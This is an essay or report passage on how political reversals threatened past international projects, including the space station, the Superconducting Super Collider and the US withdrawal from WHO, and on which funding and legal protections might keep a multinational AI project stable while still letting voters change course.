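On 23 June 1993 the US House of Representatives rejected an amendment to cancel the space station by 216 votes to 215, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The station's estimated development cost had been $8 billion in 1984, and by 1993 the scaled-back version cost $25 billion. A year earlier the House had backed the station by 237 to 181, but an election had since brought in 114 new members, many eager to cut spending. President Clinton's administration had lobbied hard for the station, and the head of NASA had telephoned more than 100 wavering members in 36 hours.

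Europe, Japan and Canada had been partners in the station since 1988, so having foreign partners had not made it safe. Local jobs probably decided the vote. Members from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the work took place, supported the station almost unanimously. California had more than 4,000 station workers, and its votes give a rough measure of what contracts are worth:

| Share voting to keep the station | California | Rest of the House |
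|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 39% |
| Republicans | 86% | 62% |

If California's members had voted like the rest of their parties, the station would have had about eight fewer votes and lost. Even so, 18 Californians voted to end it, including one who said many of his constituents worked on it.

Five days later, a second attempt to end the station failed by 220 to 196, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (1993). That September, the United States and Russia agreed to build the station together, which meant that cancelling it would also have damaged American policy towards Russia. In June 1994 the House backed the station by 278 to 155. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) lists the Russian agreement among the main reasons, along with the redesign and lower costs, so the larger margin cannot be credited to the agreement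 alone.

The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, had no such partner. The day after the one-vote result, the House voted 280 to 150 to end it, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The Senate voted 57 to 42 in September to keep it, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296* (1993). In October the House voted again to end it, by 282 to 143 according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993), and the Senate agreed. The United States had spent about $2 billion of a projected $11 billion, and workers had dug 11 miles of a 54-mile tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives*.

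The US government had hoped other countries would contribute $1.7 billion to the Superconducting Super Collider. By September 1992 it had obtained about $15 million, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). Most of that was a discount the government counted as a contribution, because Russian and Chinese laboratories had agreed to make parts for about half the American price. Only Japan could have closed the gap, by contributing more than $1 billion. But Japanese officials told GAO that they first needed to see strong support from the president and Congress, and the lack of foreign money was one of the things weakening that support.

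A joint AI project could break this kind of deadlock with conditional commitments. Each member would pass a law that releases its money once the others have passed theirs, so that no member has to commit first.

Foreign money might not have saved the collider. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, also describes cost overruns, clashes between physicists and engineers, and a reputation in Congress for poor management. He concludes that the project was too large for one country to pursue mostly alone. President Reagan's administration had launched it to restore American leadership in physics, which made it hard to offer other countries more than a junior role.

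CERN's Large Hadron Collider went over budget, with its cost rising from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. Riordan argues that the project survived partly because ministries settled such problems in CERN's council, usually by consensus, and it did not face a yearly vote on whether to continue. It also had financial backing from more than 20 countries before the council finally approved it.

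### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His administration sent formal notice two days later and declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), the United States had been responsible for 22 percent of members' compulsory dues and was usually the largest donor. It stopped paying at once, without waiting for the year's notice to end. WHO cut almost 3,000 posts in 2025, or 22 percent of its staff.

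The same notice period had kept the United States in WHO once before. Trump first gave notice in 2020, but he lost that year's election, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. A year's notice gives voters a chance to intervene only if the government gives notice in the last year of its term. To cover a whole four-year term, the notice period would have to last four years, which few governments would accept.

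Congress tried to protect WHO's income when it approved U.S. membership. It reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the United States first paid what it owed for the organisation's current financial year (U.S. Congress, 1948). The president withdrew the country without paying. *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) puts the debt at roughly $260 million, while *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) puts it at over $130 million. The two figures may cover different years' dues.

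The condition still gave the other members grounds to treat the United States as a member. Just Security concluded that the country had not legally left, and in May 2026 the other members in effect took the same view. They decided to suspend the American vote from May 2027 unless the United States paid arrears that Geneva Solutions put at $280 million, and only a current member can lose its vote. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that they made the decision by consensus and without debate. The decision preserves the claim to the arrears and might make it easier for a later president to return, but it has not replaced the missing money.

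On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more international bodies "as soon as possible". *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The Senate had approved one of the listed agreements, the UN climate convention, in 1992, but this did not stop Trump from ordering an exit. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows, so it also covers bodies that a state cannot formally leave, such as the UN University, which has no member states.

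The list is long, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that it includes only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. The United States kept its seats in the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the most votes. ITER and the space station are not on the list either. This is mildly encouraging for a joint AI project in which A has a large say, but less so for one designed to limit A's influence, because the United States had little influence in most of the bodies on the list.

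### Which protection stops which reversal

| Protection | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year appropriation | The refusal of an annual budget | A new law that takes back unspent money |
| Prepaid fund held abroad | A refused budget or unpaid dues, until the money runs out | Withdrawal, or the loss of chips and sites |
| Contracts and sites in many constituencies | The refusal of an annual budget | A leader who can cancel the agreement alone |
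| Private co-owners with enforceable rights | A cheap cancellation or withdrawal | A government willing to pay compensation |
| Early visible benefits | Reversals over cost | Reversals over security or ideology |
| Scheduled renegotiation | Withdrawal as a way to get better terms | Withdrawal by a government that wants no deal |

Approving several years of funding at once is the simplest protection, but the legislature can still take the money back until the government pays it out. In July 2025 the US Congress took back about $9 billion that it had already approved, mostly for foreign aid. A legislature could not take back money already paid to a trustee in another country.

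If the example project's members wanted to fund it one year ahead, they would deposit €10 billion once, including €2.5 billion from B, and then make their usual yearly payments. If a new parliament in B refused the next budget, the project would have a year to find other money or persuade the parliament to reconsider. The trustee should release the money in stages, for work the members have approved, and return B's unspent share if the project ends. A deposit covering several years would protect the project for longer, but would leave a new government paying for plans it had no part in making.

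Spreading contracts widely helped to save the space station in 1993. This would be harder for an AI project, because a finished data centre employs few people and every extra site adds to the cost of security. Members could spread research posts, chip packaging and cooling equipment more easily than the model weights or the training code. Spreading contracts works on legislators, who vote on budgets, but it did nothing to keep the United States in WHO, because the president could withdraw without them.

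Private owners can sue when a government breaks a promise. In 1996 the US Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate savings banks for losses after Congress changed rules it had promised them by contract, though it did not have to restore the old rules. Intelsat had a private owner from the start in COMSAT, its American manager. According to Forethought, telephone and telegraph companies held half of COMSAT's shares and the public held the rest. COMSAT's first share sale raised $200 million, and a president who abandoned Intelsat would have angered those investors. But companies can also lose interest in a project, and may press it to put profit before safety.

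Early benefits have to be things people can use. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep paying as its investment grew. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, when it had produced only part of a tunnel and some equipment. An AI project could put a first model into hospitals and tax offices within a couple of years, ideally before the next election in each member state. However, WHO had helped to eradicate smallpox and still lost its largest donor, so useful results do not guarantee continued support.

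Scheduled renegotiation suits governments that would rather get better terms than leave. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It won lower costs and withdrew its notice before the waiting period ended. A fixed date for talks, like Intelsat's, lets such a government wait instead of giving notice. Intelsat's members negotiated for about two years before Japan and Australia's compromise led to an agreed text in May 1971, so an AI project should start talks well before the old terms expire. A review every five years would give nearly every elected government one chance to reopen the terms. It would also let every member regularly demand concessions, so the old terms should continue if the talks fail.

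No item in the table stops a determined president who has the legal power to leave. For A, the most useful protection would be a law like the one on NATO, combined with a prepaid fund. The law might fail in court, but the case would take time, and the fund would pay for the work in the meantime.

### Should voters be able to change course?

These protections are meant to make it hard for an elected government to do what it promised its voters. Critics can reasonably object to that, especially when the technology may be dangerous. Suppose voters in B elect a party that wants to stop building more powerful AI. The election may change very little if B's money is already abroad, its companies can sue, and half its constituencies depend on the contracts.

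The protections can also keep a bad project going. One opponent of the space station called it "the biggest pork barrel ever sent into space", meaning spending that serves local interests. Riordan sees it as an advantage that national parliaments could not summon CERN's managers to testify. But congressional hearings also exposed the US collider's overruns and management failures, and an AI project would need at least as much scrutiny.

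Defenders can answer that democratic governments often bind their successors, for instance by issuing 30-year bonds. The voters of A, C, D and E also have a claim, because their governments gave up other plans when they relied on B. And B can still leave if it gives notice and pays its debts. These points answer the objection about money fairly well, but voters who think a training run is dangerous care more about stopping it than about getting money back.

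Leaving might not stop the run, since the other members could continue without B. B's new government would then have given up its vote and its access to safety tests. It could have more influence by staying and trying to persuade a second member to join it in using the emergency shutdown proposed earlier, which requires two members. This argument is weaker if A has most of the votes and can restart the work.

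It would be better to protect some commitments more strongly than others. Funding for security, safety testing and the safe closure of sites should be hard to withdraw, because a sudden cut could endanger everyone. Members should be able to withdraw easily from funding a new, larger model. Each member's legislature could vote on whether to fund each major training run after seeing the latest safety test results. If it refused, the member would stop paying for that run but would remain in the project and still have to fund security. The project's next model would be less certain, but a new government could change course without having to leave.
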